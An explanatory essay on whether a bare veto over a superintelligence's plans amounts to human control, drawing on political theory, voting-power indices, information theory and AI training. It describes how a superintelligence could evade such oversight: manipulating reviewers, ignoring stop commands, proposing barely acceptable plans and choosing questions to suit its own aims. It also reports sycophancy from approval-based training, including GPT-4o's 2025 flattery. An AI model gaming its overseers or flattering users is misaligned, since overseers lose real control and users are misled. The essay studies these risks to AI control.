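# Whether a bare accept-or-reject veto gives humans control over a superintelligence

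## What would a veto over a superintelligence consist of?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. People who write about how to control one, if one is ever built, have often looked for a way to keep a human decision between its plans and its actions. One of the simplest is a veto. The machine makes its own plans, and before it acts on one it shows the plan to a person or committee, who can accept or reject it. If they can do nothing else, the power is a *bare veto*. They cannot amend the plan, replace it with their own or order the machine to produce another. Shareholders are in roughly this position when directors ask them to approve a merger the directors have already negotiated, because they can reject the deal but cannot rewrite it. It is not at all obvious how much control a bare veto would give the people who held it.

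### Genies and sovereigns

The usual terms for types of superintelligence come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* sorts possible systems into four "castes". An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of open-ended, long-range goals. A tool is software that pursues no goals. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, a guide for an online group reading the book, points out that even an AI that worked at an office and never took over the world could count as a sovereign. She distinguishes systems by how far they pursue goals and how much continuing say people have in what they do. A sovereign has goals and, in the pure case, makes all its decisions itself.

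Bostrom doubted that genies and sovereigns differ very deeply. A sovereign whose goal was to do whatever people would have commanded a genie to do would behave much like a genie, and a superintelligent genie could often predict commands before anyone gave them. He thought oracles, genies and sovereigns differ mainly in the precautions each allows. Engineers can box an oracle by restricting its contact with the world to one narrow channel, but they cannot box a sovereign, because its purpose is to act in the world. Nearly everything therefore depends on the sovereign having the right goals from the start. Bostrom also imagined a "genie-with-a-preview", which predicts the main results of a command and asks for confirmation before it proceeds, and he remarked that a sovereign could do the same. A veto would apply to a sovereign that has to ask for confirmation, though it is debatable whether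 such a machine would still be a sovereign.

### The Last Judge, the donors and ratification

The idea of such a veto is older than Bostrom's book. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) tried to say what goal a superintelligence should have, and he discussed a veto as a possible check on his answer. People often ask for things they would not want if they knew more, like a man who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond that is really in box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown closer to the people they wish they were, and should act where those improved wishes agree. He meant this only as a starting point, since people with improved wishes might want to replace the scheme or switch it off. In a later reference article, *Coherent extrapolated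 volition (alignment target)*, he reserved this goal for builders who were extremely confident that they could give an AI something so complicated.

Nobody could say in advance what a machine with this goal would do, so in the 2004 paper Yudkowsky asked whether the programmers should look at the predicted outcome before they irrevocably started the machine. They might appoint a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded, who would look at the outcome and return one bit, 1 or 0. The judge could not say what was wrong or ask for a change. Yudkowsky thought that a finished theory of safe AI might require a Last Judge, but he warned that the post would be hard to set up safely, and he worried that even a good future would horrify whoever looked at it. He was firmer about a general rule that people should trust nothing until they have seen that it works better than they do. By that rule,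 the programmers should hold back until the machine is clearly better than they are at checking whether such machines work sensibly. It is not clear what a human judge would add after that point, and Yudkowsky left the matter to the future theory.

Six years later, Yudkowsky was considering a different veto holder. Replying online in December 2010 to someone who found it frightening that he would run this process on the whole of humanity, he wrote that he looked favourably on giving a binary veto, "though not detailed control", to the donors who supported his research institute. Each donor's weight would depend on the share of income given, or on some other measure of effort, rather than on the sum. The veto would belong to a computed composite of what the donors would want if they were wiser and knew more, and the composite's only power would be to reject once. The same extrapolation would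 therefore run a second time on a smaller group, and the donors would not vote in person.

He also conceded that the main process would need a further amendment so that it did not deliberately aim for an outcome that only just got past the veto. A machine that can predict what its judge will accept can plan for an outcome that is barely acceptable, and the veto itself does not prevent this.

Bostrom gave the idea a more general form, which he called ratification. It is one of four choices he listed for the designers of a superintelligence, along with the AI's goals, its decision theory (the rule by which it chooses among actions) and its epistemology (the rule by which it weighs evidence). The designers must decide whether humans should review the AI's plans before they take effect and, if so, by what procedure. An oracle's output is already subject to human review, because people decide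 what to do with what it tells them, but the designers of a genie or a sovereign have to choose whether to require it.

In his example, before programmers launch a sovereign that would carry out humanity's extrapolated wishes, they build an oracle whose only job is to predict what that sovereign would do. The oracle shows the reviewer pictures of the future. It gives the number of sentient beings at various dates, their average, highest and lowest levels of well-being, and intimate biographies of a few randomly selected individuals. It also points out matters that the reviewer had not thought to ask about. If the future looks ruined, the programmers scrap the code and try something else. This lets them catch a catastrophic error before they launch the sovereign.

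A preview also has less obvious drawbacks. Extrapolated volition is attractive partly because it might stop rival groups from fighting over the machine, since each can expect wiser people to come round to its view. Groups that learn from a preview that they have lost have a reason to reopen the bargain, and sponsors who see the outcome may demand more for themselves. Bostrom also feared that a sponsor who wanted the machine to do whatever is morally right might lose the will to proceed on learning what morality required, and that a reviewer who could reject every proposal would shape the future to fit current tastes.

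These drawbacks are real but much smaller than the benefit. Anyone who thinks there is a substantial chance that the machine will destroy the world would be reckless to give up an effective check just to avoid a quarrel among the sponsors. Bostrom concluded that, on balance, it would be prudent to use a preview if one were available. He recommended something close to a bare veto. The reviewer should not adjust the details of the outcome but should be able to reject it, and only a few times before the project is ended. The limit matters because a reviewer with unlimited vetoes could keep rejecting drafts until one suited her, which would be another way of adjusting the details.

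### Why a veto attracts designers

Nobody knows how to write down everything that people value in a form that a machine could safely pursue. A veto seems to avoid this problem because people only have to recognise a bad plan, without being able to write a good one. In some fields, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Bostrom observed that finding a mathematical proof may take insight beyond any human, while a simple mechanical procedure can check the proof once someone has produced it. A plan for the world may not be as easy to check, and he also said that checking gives no protection where people cannot verify the answer.

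A second attraction of a veto is that refusing looks more cautious than approving. Yudkowsky at first built this idea into extrapolated volition itself, by requiring less agreement among people's improved wishes to prevent something than to bring something about. He reasoned that a prohibition typically rules out a narrow range of possible futures, whereas an instruction steers humanity into such a range. Before he finished the paper, he moved these rules out of the core of the design because he feared they would make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace. His worry is an early sign that a strong veto also protects whatever is already in place, including the mistakes.

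### The arrangement and its assumptions

In Bostrom's example and both of Yudkowsky's proposals, the veto applies only to the launch. The judge looks at one forecast of more or less everything and has no role once the machine is running. A veto over a working sovereign is ongoing, because the machine submits one plan after another for an answer. The machine is the *proposer*, the only party that writes proposals, and the person or body that answers is the *veto holder*. A plan to turn part of the Sahara into forest might contain ten thousand details, and a veto holder who objected to one of them would have to accept it along with the rest or refuse the whole plan. What happens after a refusal is the *fallback*. Nothing might change, the machine might return with another plan when it chooses, or the project might end, as it does after the last of Bostrom's permitted refusals.

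If people review each plan separately, an early mistake need not determine everything that follows. Bostrom saw a similar advantage in genies, which could carry out a large change in stages, with a chance for review at each one. Reviewing each plan also takes more work. Grace notes that a daily check would cause little delay even if the machine did unimaginably many tasks in between, but that things could get very slow if people had to understand every decision about how the AI used its internal resources. Closely supervised AIs might then lose out to more autonomous ones. Somebody therefore has to decide how large a step the machine may take without approval.

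The rules also have to specify what happens if nobody answers. Under *prior approval*, a plan waits until someone accepts it. Under a *right of objection*, it goes ahead unless someone rejects it, normally by a deadline. Suppose the machine submits a plan on Monday to release a plastic-eating microbe into the oceans, and the committee is still arguing when Friday's deadline passes. The microbe stays in the laboratory under prior approval but is released under a right of objection. The same applies to plans that nobody has had time to read. Under a right of objection, a machine that submits plans faster than people can read them will act on some that no human has looked at. Prior approval prevents this but makes the machine wait for reviewers, which is a serious loss if a plan at the back of the queue would stop an epidemic.

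The Last Judge is most naturally read as prior approval, since the programmers would wait for the 1. The donors' single no looks more like an objection. The difference between the two would hardly matter for a computed composite, which would always return an answer, but it matters for people, who get tired, disagree and miss deadlines.

In its simplest form, a veto rests on three assumptions: the machine describes its plan truthfully and leaves out nothing that would change the answer, the veto holder understands the description well enough to tell a good plan from a bad one, and the machine obeys a rejection. These assumptions are worth granting for now because a veto has limits even when they hold.

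Each of these can fail. Bostrom warned that an untrustworthy oracle might use its answers to manipulate its readers psychologically, and he suggested comparing the answers of several oracles that could not communicate. Understanding fails if a machine is wrong about what people value and has not detected the error, because it then cannot point out the features of a plan that they would hate. Obedience can fail too. Bostrom argued that a "stop" command works only when the failure is benign, because a genie that has adopted its existing command as a final goal will disregard any attempt to cancel it.

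People can defeat a veto as well. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, an essay about a veto held by an extrapolated person with an off switch, describes a sensible team whose judge keeps refusing. The team concludes, reasonably but wrongly, that the switch is faulty. Because a rival is close to launching something worse, the team disables the switch and goes ahead. Bostrom had made a similar point about tripwires, mechanisms that shut an AI down when they detect dangerous activity. They add no safety if impatient managers make some token change and turn the system back on. Relying on a veto therefore means assuming that the project's staff will obey it, as well as the machine. The essay compares the judge to a seatbelt, which is useful to a sane driver but extremely dangerous to one who believes it protects against every possible effect of a crash.

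## How does the power to block differ from the power to direct?

A working veto lets the people reviewing a superintelligence's plans stop any plan they dislike from taking effect. This is *blocking power*, the ability to prevent an outcome. The reviewers may still have very little *directing power*, the ability to bring about an outcome they choose. If they want a cure for malaria but the machine only proposes telescopes, they can accept the telescopes or get nothing. Political writers worked out this difference long ago, mostly while arguing about who should have a say in making laws and filling offices.

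### Resolving and rejecting

In Book 11 of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu distinguished the power of resolving from the power of rejecting. The power of resolving is the right to make law on one's own authority or to amend what others have made. The power of rejecting is the right to annul a resolution that someone else has taken, as the tribunes could in Rome. Amending therefore counts as directing, and a bare veto, which doesn't allow amendments, is purely a power of rejecting.

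He added that a person who can reject may also have a right to approve, but that someone who approves is merely declaring that they do not intend to reject. This is exactly true of a right of objection, because the plan goes ahead unless someone objects. When prior approval is required, a yes does more because the plan cannot proceed without it, but it still only allows a plan that another party wrote. Whether giving that required yes makes someone a co-author of the plan is a separate question.

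Montesquieu gave the power to reject laws to people he would not have trusted to make them. On taxation, where others had most to gain by corrupting the hereditary nobles, he thought the nobles should only be able to reject laws. The monarch needed a veto to stop the legislature from stripping him of his powers, but liberty would be lost if he could also make laws. In this scheme, a veto protects a position its holder already has, since the monarch also runs the executive. An elected chamber makes laws on the people's behalf. People whose only power over a superintelligence was a bare veto could reject proposals as the monarch could, but they would have no ministers, no army and no chamber of their own to write the laws.

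Montesquieu also thought that the legislature should not be able to halt the executive, whose work often consists of "momentary operations". He blamed the Roman tribunes, who had this power, for a great deal of harm. He thought the legislature should instead examine how the executive has carried out its laws. A superintelligence would do both executive and legislative work. Rerouting electricity around a failed power station is execution, while redesigning the grid is closer to legislation. On Montesquieu's principle, people would veto plans like the redesign and inspect actions like the rerouting afterwards. Inspecting afterwards is sensible only where people can still undo what was done.

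In *The Federalist 66* (1788), Alexander Hamilton applied the distinction to appointments. Critics of the proposed US Constitution feared that senators would be too lenient when judging the impeachment of officials they had helped to appoint. Hamilton replied that the Senate would not choose those officials. It could defeat the president's choice and oblige him to make another, but it could "only ratify or reject". Senators might approve a nominee while preferring someone else, because they had no positive objection to him and could not be sure that the next nominee would be their favourite, or any better. Their approval would therefore be weak evidence of what they wanted, as would a committee's approval of a machine's plan for the oceans if the committee accepted it because it was tolerable and the next might be worse.

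Hamilton had a motive to play down the Senate's role, since he was answering the charge that it would feel too attached to its appointees. But he took the same view in *The Federalist 76*, in a passage reproduced in the University of Chicago Press' *Article 2, Section 2, Clauses 2 and 3*. He wrote that everyone who took office would be the president's choice, "though perhaps not in the first degree", because a rejection could only make way for another of his own nominations. The Senate can therefore push the president down his list, but it cannot make him nominate its own candidates. It is still in a somewhat stronger position than humans with only a veto over a superintelligence, because the president has to nominate someone else to fill the empty office, while a superintelligence need not make another proposal.

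### Coleman's two measures

The sociologist James Coleman turned the distinction into arithmetic. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, analysed the power to initiate or prevent action that the rules of a voting body give its members. The economist Dennis Leech sets out the formulas. As Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, explains, the method is to list every possible combination of votes for and against a proposal and to count each combination once. A combination is winning if the proposal passes and losing if it fails. A member's vote is decisive in a winning combination if the proposal would fail without it. The two measures are then:

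- power to prevent = the member's decisive votes ÷ the number of winning combinations
- power to initiate = the member's decisive votes ÷ the number of losing combinations

When an AI and a human must both vote yes for a plan to pass, only one of the four possible combinations of votes passes it. The human's vote is decisive in that combination, because the plan fails if she changes her vote, so her power to prevent is 1 ÷ 1, or 1, the maximum. The plan fails in the other three combinations. She can make it pass by changing her vote in only one of them, where the AI votes yes, so her power to initiate is 1 ÷ 3.

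A dictator scores 1 on both of Coleman's measures, the power to block action and the power to initiate it. An AI that needed nobody's approval would be a dictator in this sense, and the human would score 0 on both. If she has a veto, she and the AI each score 1 for blocking and 1/3 for initiating, so they have equal power by Coleman's measures.

The human and the AI plainly do not have equal power under a bare veto, because only the AI can propose a plan. A voting-power index misses this difference because it assumes a proposal already exists and measures who can block or pass it, ignoring who wrote it. Consider the losing combination in which the human is in favour and the AI is against. In practice no vote would take place, because the AI would not have proposed the plan. If the AI changed its mind, it could propose the plan and get it passed, whereas the human can only respond to what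 the AI proposes, even if she changes hers. Control over proposals may be the largest advantage that either party has.

The index is more informative about the effect of adding people. Suppose five humans each hold a separate veto over the same AI. Each person's power to prevent is still 1, but 63 of the 64 combinations are now losing, so each person's power to initiate falls from 1/3 to 1/63. Extra veto holders make action rarer without giving anyone more say over what the action is. Coleman found that the United Nations Security Council was nearly immobilised as originally designed, and that enlarging it reduced its powers further.

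The opposite arrangement is a fire alarm, which any one member of a group can set off. In a group of two, each member has a power to initiate of 1 and a power to prevent of only 1/3. Under a simple majority rule, each member's two scores are the same. Leech suggests this is one reason many writers on voting treated Coleman's pair of numbers as a restatement of a better-known single number, the Banzhaf index. For the human and the AI, that index is 1/2, the harmonic mean of 1 and 1/3. The index alone doesn't show that the human can block any action but has little power to initiate one.

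Leech treats counting every combination of votes once as a description of members' rights, since each member is free to vote either way. It is not a prediction that people vote at random. Coleman likewise presented his analysis as an input to predictions about behaviour, and did not think it was enough to make them on its own.

### The American veto at the International Monetary Fund

The United States has held a veto of this kind at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for eighty years. The IMF, which lends to countries in financial crisis, gives its members votes roughly in proportion to the money they commit, and major policy decisions need 85 percent of the total. The United States has 16.49 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025). If it votes no, the other 190 members can reach at most 83.51 percent, and the decision fails.

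The United States could not pass a decision even if the next five members joined it. The voting table that accompanies the IMF's *Appendix I. International Reserves* (2025) lists those five as Japan, China, Germany, France and the United Kingdom. Together, the six would have about 42 percent of the vote, roughly half of what they would need.

Leech (2002), in *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund*, calculated Coleman's scores from the votes members held in 1999, when the United States had 17.55 percent. He found the following for the Fund's board of governors, on which all 178 members then sat.

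| Majority required | US power to prevent | US power to initiate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 85 percent | 1 | 0.000012 |

Raising the voting threshold from 50 to 85 percent increases the United States' power to block from high to complete, but reduces its power to direct to about one in 80,000. Japan, with 6.3 percent of the votes, has practically the same power to direct at the higher threshold. On these figures, the veto gives the United States almost no advantage over Japan in getting things done.

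In 1943, John Maynard Keynes led the British side in the negotiations that created the International Monetary Fund. The Americans, who expected a third of the votes, wanted the main decisions to require a four-fifths majority, which would give them a veto. Keynes objected that the rule would limit their power to obtain changes they wanted as much as it would increase their power to stop changes they did not want. They insisted on it because, in Leech's account, they did not trust the new institutions. A veto suits a party that has more fear than hope about what a new body might do, and many people feel this way about superintelligence.

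A veto can survive while its holder's other influence shrinks. In 1969 IMF members raised the voting threshold for major decisions from 80 to 85 percent so that the United States could contribute less and keep its veto. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) describes the same policy over a longer period, with the United States letting its voting share fall while protecting its power to block major decisions. That share is now half its original size, but the country's formal blocking power is intact. Humans could likewise keep a formal veto over a superintelligence while losing control of nearly everything else.

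A party with a veto can block a change simply by not acting. In 2023 the International Monetary Fund's governors approved an increase in members' financial commitments, which could not take effect without American participation. Presidents Biden and Trump both asked Congress to authorise it, but as of December 2025 Congress had not done so, and the increase had not taken effect.

The tiny figure in the table does not measure American influence in general. The Fund rarely takes formal votes, and Leech regards the voting rules as the background against which members bargain to reach consensus. Most ordinary decisions need only half the votes, and the United States is the largest contributor. Several studies cited by the Congressional Research Service suggest that American allies tend to get better terms from such institutions. But most of these advantages do not come from the veto, so people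 whose only power over a superintelligence was a veto would not have them.

### A test of control

Votes are only one way to exercise control. A more general test is whether, if the human had wanted something different, the outcome would have changed to match. A driver with a working steering wheel passes this test. She turned left because she wanted to, and if she had wanted to turn right, the car would have gone right.

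In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza describe a learner in a car with dual controls. She steers to the right and the instructor does nothing, but he would have taken over and made the car go right if she had begun to steer any other way. Fischer and Ravizza say that the learner has "guidance control", because she really does steer the car round the corner, but lacks "regulative control", which would include the power to make it go somewhere else. They argue that guidance control is enough for moral responsibility. The test requires something closer to regulative control, so the learner fails it, because the car would have gone right even if she had wanted to go left.

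A driving instructor with a second steering wheel can be in full control of the car for a whole journey without touching anything, because the car would have gone left if he had wanted it to. Rare intervention is therefore no objection to a scheme of human oversight, provided that the overseers have the power to direct the system and not just to block it.

People who can only block a superintelligence's plans can't choose what happens instead, like a passenger who has a brake but no steering wheel. If the driver is heading for the mountains and she wants to go to the coast or the city, she can stop the car, but either way she ends up at the side of the same mountain road. She can still avoid the mountains, which may matter a great deal if the driver is about to go over a cliff. But the driver's route also determines where the car stops, just as a superintelligence's earlier plans may determine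 what people are left with when they refuse the next one.

A superintelligence that wanted to please people might give them everything they hoped for even if they had no veto. In the same way, a driver who asks his passenger where she would like to go and takes her there would do so even if her brake were disconnected. To find out how much control a veto gives, one has to hold the machine's aims fixed and ask what changes because people can refuse. Some of the change may come before any refusal, as when the driver avoids a road because he expects the passenger to brake on it.

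In *Democracy, Electoral and Contestatory* (2000), the philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes two ways in which a people can control its government. Voters indirectly author the laws by choosing the politicians who make them, which helps bring good policies forward. They can also act as editors by challenging particular decisions through courts, ombudsmen and similar bodies, which helps weed out bad policies. Pettit calls it a false negative when a government overlooks a policy that would serve people's common interests, and a false positive when it adopts one that does not. A veto guards only against false positives, because humans cannot use it to obtain a malaria cure that a superintelligence never proposes.

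Someone with only a veto has less control than a newspaper editor, who can cut a paragraph, send an article back with queries or commission a different one. If editors could only refuse to print articles, reporters would decide what to write, and editors could not replace the articles they rejected.

### Whether a no deserves more trust than a yes

There is still a respectable argument for granting the power to block rather than the power to direct. Yudkowsky relied on it when he proposed that humanity's improved wishes should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. He wanted the process to be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no,'" because a machine's prediction of what people would want can go wrong in several ways. The predicted wishes may be uncertain, they may contradict one another, or they may belong to future selves so changed that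 nobody today could understand them. He thought these defects should weaken an instruction to do something much more than they weaken a warning against it.

His example was cheesecake. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot grasp. This is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but probably not a good reason to encourage people today to fill their lives with cheesecake. If the prediction turns out to be wrong, we will have lost very little by banning the destruction, whereas we would have lost a great deal by reorganising human life around cheesecake.

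The argument only partly carries over to a human veto. In Yudkowsky's scheme, the warning comes from people who know more and have thought longer, so it deserves attention even when nobody understands it. A person who rejects a superintelligence's plan knows less than the machine does, so her refusal lacks that authority. The remaining argument for the veto is that a mistaken refusal does less damage than a mistaken approval. This is often true, particularly when the plan is irreversible and the machine can resubmit it later. It is false when the plan is urgent, and less reliable when refusals accumulate, because people who reject every plan have in effect chosen the fallback, whatever that is.

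Montesquieu's reason for granting vetoes applies better to a superintelligence, because it depends on what the holders might do with their power and not on how much they know. A small group that could direct a superintelligence could order it to make them rulers of everyone else, while a group with only a veto could accept such a plan only if the superintelligence proposed it.

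## How much guidance can yes-or-no answers carry?

People with a bare veto cannot write plans, but they might still guide a superintelligence if it learned from their answers what they wanted. How far they could guide it depends partly on how much information each answer contains. Engineers measure information in bits. One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers, such as whether a fair coin landed heads.

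### What one answer can do

An answer that the listener could have guessed carries less than a bit. If a judge approves a fraction p of the plans she sees, the average information in each of her answers, which engineers call the entropy, is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A judge who approves half of the plans conveys one bit with each answer. If she approves 95 in 100, a plausible rate for someone who reviews a machine's requests in bulk, each answer conveys about 0.29 bits on average. Refusals account for about 0.22 of that. A yes carries only log₂ (1/0.95), or 0.07 bits, because it was expected, while a no carries log₂ (1/0.05), or 4.3 bits. If she judged a thousand plans a year, her answers would contain about 286 bits, roughly what a computer uses to store 36 letters.

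These figures are upper limits. If a judge decided by tossing a coin, each answer would carry a full bit of information, but none about her wishes. A superintelligence that could already predict all her answers would gain no information from them. This need not be bad for her, since it might avoid whatever it predicts she would refuse, without asking.

W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), limits how well a regulator with few responses can keep a system steady against disturbances. If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same response, the number of possible outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. A regulator with two responses that faces 1,024 disturbances is left with at least 512 outcomes, because each response can turn only one disturbance into any given outcome.

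A veto partly escapes this law. Ashby's condition requires different plans to lead to different outcomes when they get the same answer. This holds for a yes, which leaves each plan unchanged, but not for a no, which replaces every plan with the same fallback. A veto holder who rejects everything therefore gets a completely predictable result without having to read any of the plans.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit that covers both kinds of response. They measured how far a controller can reduce uncertainty about the state in which a system ends up, and they found that:

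reduction achieved with information ≤ greatest reduction possible without it + information gathered about the system

Each bit of information that a controller gathers about a system adds at most one bit of certainty about the system's final state. In the simplest example, a system is in state 0 or state 1, and the controller can leave it alone or flip it. A controller that cannot see the state achieves nothing, since flipping an unknown state produces another unknown state. If the controller can read the state, which takes one bit, it can always bring the system to 0 by flipping the system when it reads 1.

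In this theorem, information counts only if it affects what the controller does. A veto holder may read a thousand pages about a plan, but she can only accept or reject it, so her decision can reflect at most one bit of what she read. If she approves 95 plans in 100, it reflects at most 0.29 bits on average. Under the theorem, she can remove all uncertainty by refusing everything, but then she always gets the fallback. A system can be perfectly predictable and still be in a state that nobody wants, and Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that control requires more than reducing uncertainty.

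The limit matters more when a system keeps producing new uncertainty. In a chaotic system where small errors double at every step under every available action, Touchette and Lloyd's result implies that a controller must gather at least one bit of information per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. A veto holder who wanted to keep such a project running would fall behind at 0.29 bits per answer.

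Suppose the machine could propose any of 1,024 plans, and the judge considers them all equally likely. Picking one takes log₂ 1,024, or 10, bits of information. If she would approve half of the plans, her yes narrows the field to 512 and supplies one of the ten bits. If she would approve 95 in 100, her yes leaves about 973 plans and supplies about 0.07 bits. The machine's own goals determine the rest of the choice.

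A little information can be very valuable. Suppose that one plan in a hundred would kill everyone, and that a judge rejects this plan and accepts the other 99. Her answers carry only 0.08 bits each on average, yet they save everyone. Yudkowsky's Last Judge would likewise have returned a single bit on the whole future. Bits measure how surprising an answer is, while its value depends on how much worse things would have been without it. So a veto's small capacity is not a serious objection to using it as a safeguard, provided that the judge can tell which plan is lethal. But people could not rely on it to choose among the other 99 plans, because a wonderful future and a barely tolerable one would both get a yes.

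### Many answers, and who chooses the questions

A judge who answers repeatedly can convey more. In the crudest arrangement, the machine proposes plans at random and she refuses every one until her favourite comes up. Statisticians call this rejection sampling. It can reach any plan that the machine will eventually propose, even if the machine has no information about her wishes. With 1,024 plans, it takes 1,024 tries on average, or about half as many if the machine never repeats a plan.

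A much faster way is to number the plans and ask the judge whether her favourite is among the first 512, then whether it is in the first half of the plans that remain, and so on. Ten answers are enough, because each one carries more information than an answer in the random search. The entropy formula gives only about 0.01 bits per answer for the random search, where the judge is almost certain to say no each time, and a full bit for the halving questions, where yes and no are equally likely.

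The gap widens quickly as plans become more complicated. The earlier plan to turn part of the Sahara into forest had ten thousand details. If the judge cares about only thirty of them, and each could go one of two ways, about one plan in a billion would get all thirty right. If she rejected one random plan every second, she would need about 34 years to find one. At the same pace, she could answer thirty halving questions in half a minute. If one plan in a hundred would satisfy her, random proposals would work well enough.

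Under a bare veto, the proposer decides which of these cases the veto holder is in. A complete plan is also a poor question for halving the options, because a yes puts the plan into action and ends the search. A helpful machine could avoid this by submitting outlines first. It might ask whether the northern half of the desert should stay as it is, and use the answer to guide the next draft. The veto holder could then steer it quite precisely with yes and no alone. But she can't require the machine to ask such questions, and a machine with aims opposed to hers would choose questions that served its own aims.

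Rejection can guide a search even when nobody chooses the questions. In natural selection, mutations arise at random and the environment removes the variants that do badly. Over many generations, this has produced eyes and wings. It works far better than the random search above because each generation starts from the survivors of the last. Suppose a plan consists of ten switches, each with a right and a wrong position, which again makes 1,024 possible plans. All ten start wrong. The machine proposes flipping one switch at random, and the judge refuses any flip that makes the plan worse. On average, it takes about 29 proposals to get all ten right.

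The judge has to be able to tell that a single switch has improved the plan. If the plan is useless until all ten are right, as a bridge is useless until it reaches the far bank, she can't tell which changes help, and the search is blind again. In nature, a rejection often means a death, so a veto holder who reviews plans before they take effect, and loses only time, has a considerable advantage.

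Selection also favours anything that gets past the filter, whether or not the person who set it would approve. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky describes some early biologists who believed that selection for small subpopulations would lead animals to limit their own breeding. When experimenters imposed this kind of selection in a laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. The biologists had overlooked this because they considered only solutions they would have used themselves. Similarly, a judge who rejects every plan that leaves a city too crowded might think only of new suburbs and overlook plans that reduce crowding by killing residents.

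### Training on yes and no

A proposer that picks plans at random ignores the judge's earlier answers. A machine that learns from each answer should do better, and companies already train AI systems this way. Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer can press a key to accept the suggestion or keep typing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trained the feature on these responses in 2025. The model handled over 400 million requests a day, so the responses could add up to a lot of information even if each contained little.

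They used reinforcement learning, which assigns a score to each thing a model does and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average score for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25 percent, so a model that maximises its score will show a suggestion only when it estimates that the chance of acceptance is higher than that. The real scoring rule was more complicated, but the idea was the same. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected far fewer.

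This is real guidance, and the programmers gave it without writing a single instruction. But if the same method is applied to plans for the world, a machine that loses points for a refused plan and none for proposing nothing will hold back a good plan that people would probably refuse, such as one for a vaccine they distrusted.

A single verdict also gives less guidance when the work is long. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, carries out whole tasks on its own, and one attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that a final score can show that something went wrong but is "a noisy signal for where it went wrong". If the agent tries to use a tool that does not exist and then makes hundreds of sensible moves, the mistake barely affects the score. Because the score alone gave too little guidance,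 the engineers inserted short written hints where the model could have done better, such as a list of the tools it actually had, and trained the model to behave as it did with the hint. A person who can only accept or reject the work cannot add such hints.

### Why a learner comes to seek approval

A score based on approval records that someone said yes, but not why. If a programmer accepts one suggestion because it is right and another because it only looks right, both get the same score, so training encourages both. This does little harm when people soon find out which is which, as they often do with code, but it is more dangerous when they find out late or never.

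OpenAI ran into the problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. One of several changes was a new training score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believed that the changes together had weakened the effect of its main training score, which had been limiting flattery, and that the users' ratings had probably made the flattery worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

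The checks before release had much the same weakness as the training. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI sided with the users. OpenAI normally judges such trials partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing its release.

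Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when this kind of training makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to endorse a user's false belief. In an idealised version of the training, the new probability of each reply is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × score)

where β is the strength of the training. Anything that is more common among high-scoring replies therefore becomes more common overall. Suppose that 20 percent of a model's replies are flattering, and that the exponential factor is three times as large for these as for the others. After training, 43 percent will be flattering. Doubling β raises the factor from three to nine and the share to 69 percent. A mild preference among the judges can become a strong habit in the machine.

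The same thing happens in a form of rejection sampling in which a program generates several replies and keeps the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues tested this on factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then rated them all with publicly available scoring models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the replies that agreed scored higher on average. As the program chose from more replies, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. So optimising for approval can make a machine more honest when the judges reward honesty.

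Evidence on how often human judges reward flattery is mixed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human choices between chatbot replies. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often, but by only 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of this preference appeared where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, voters on a public website favoured agreement by 23 points, while annotators from five countries leaned slightly against it.

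It therefore matters a great deal who the judges are, how they are asked, and what information the machine has about them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. A superintelligence that answered to a small committee for years would have far more information about its members than any such profile contains.

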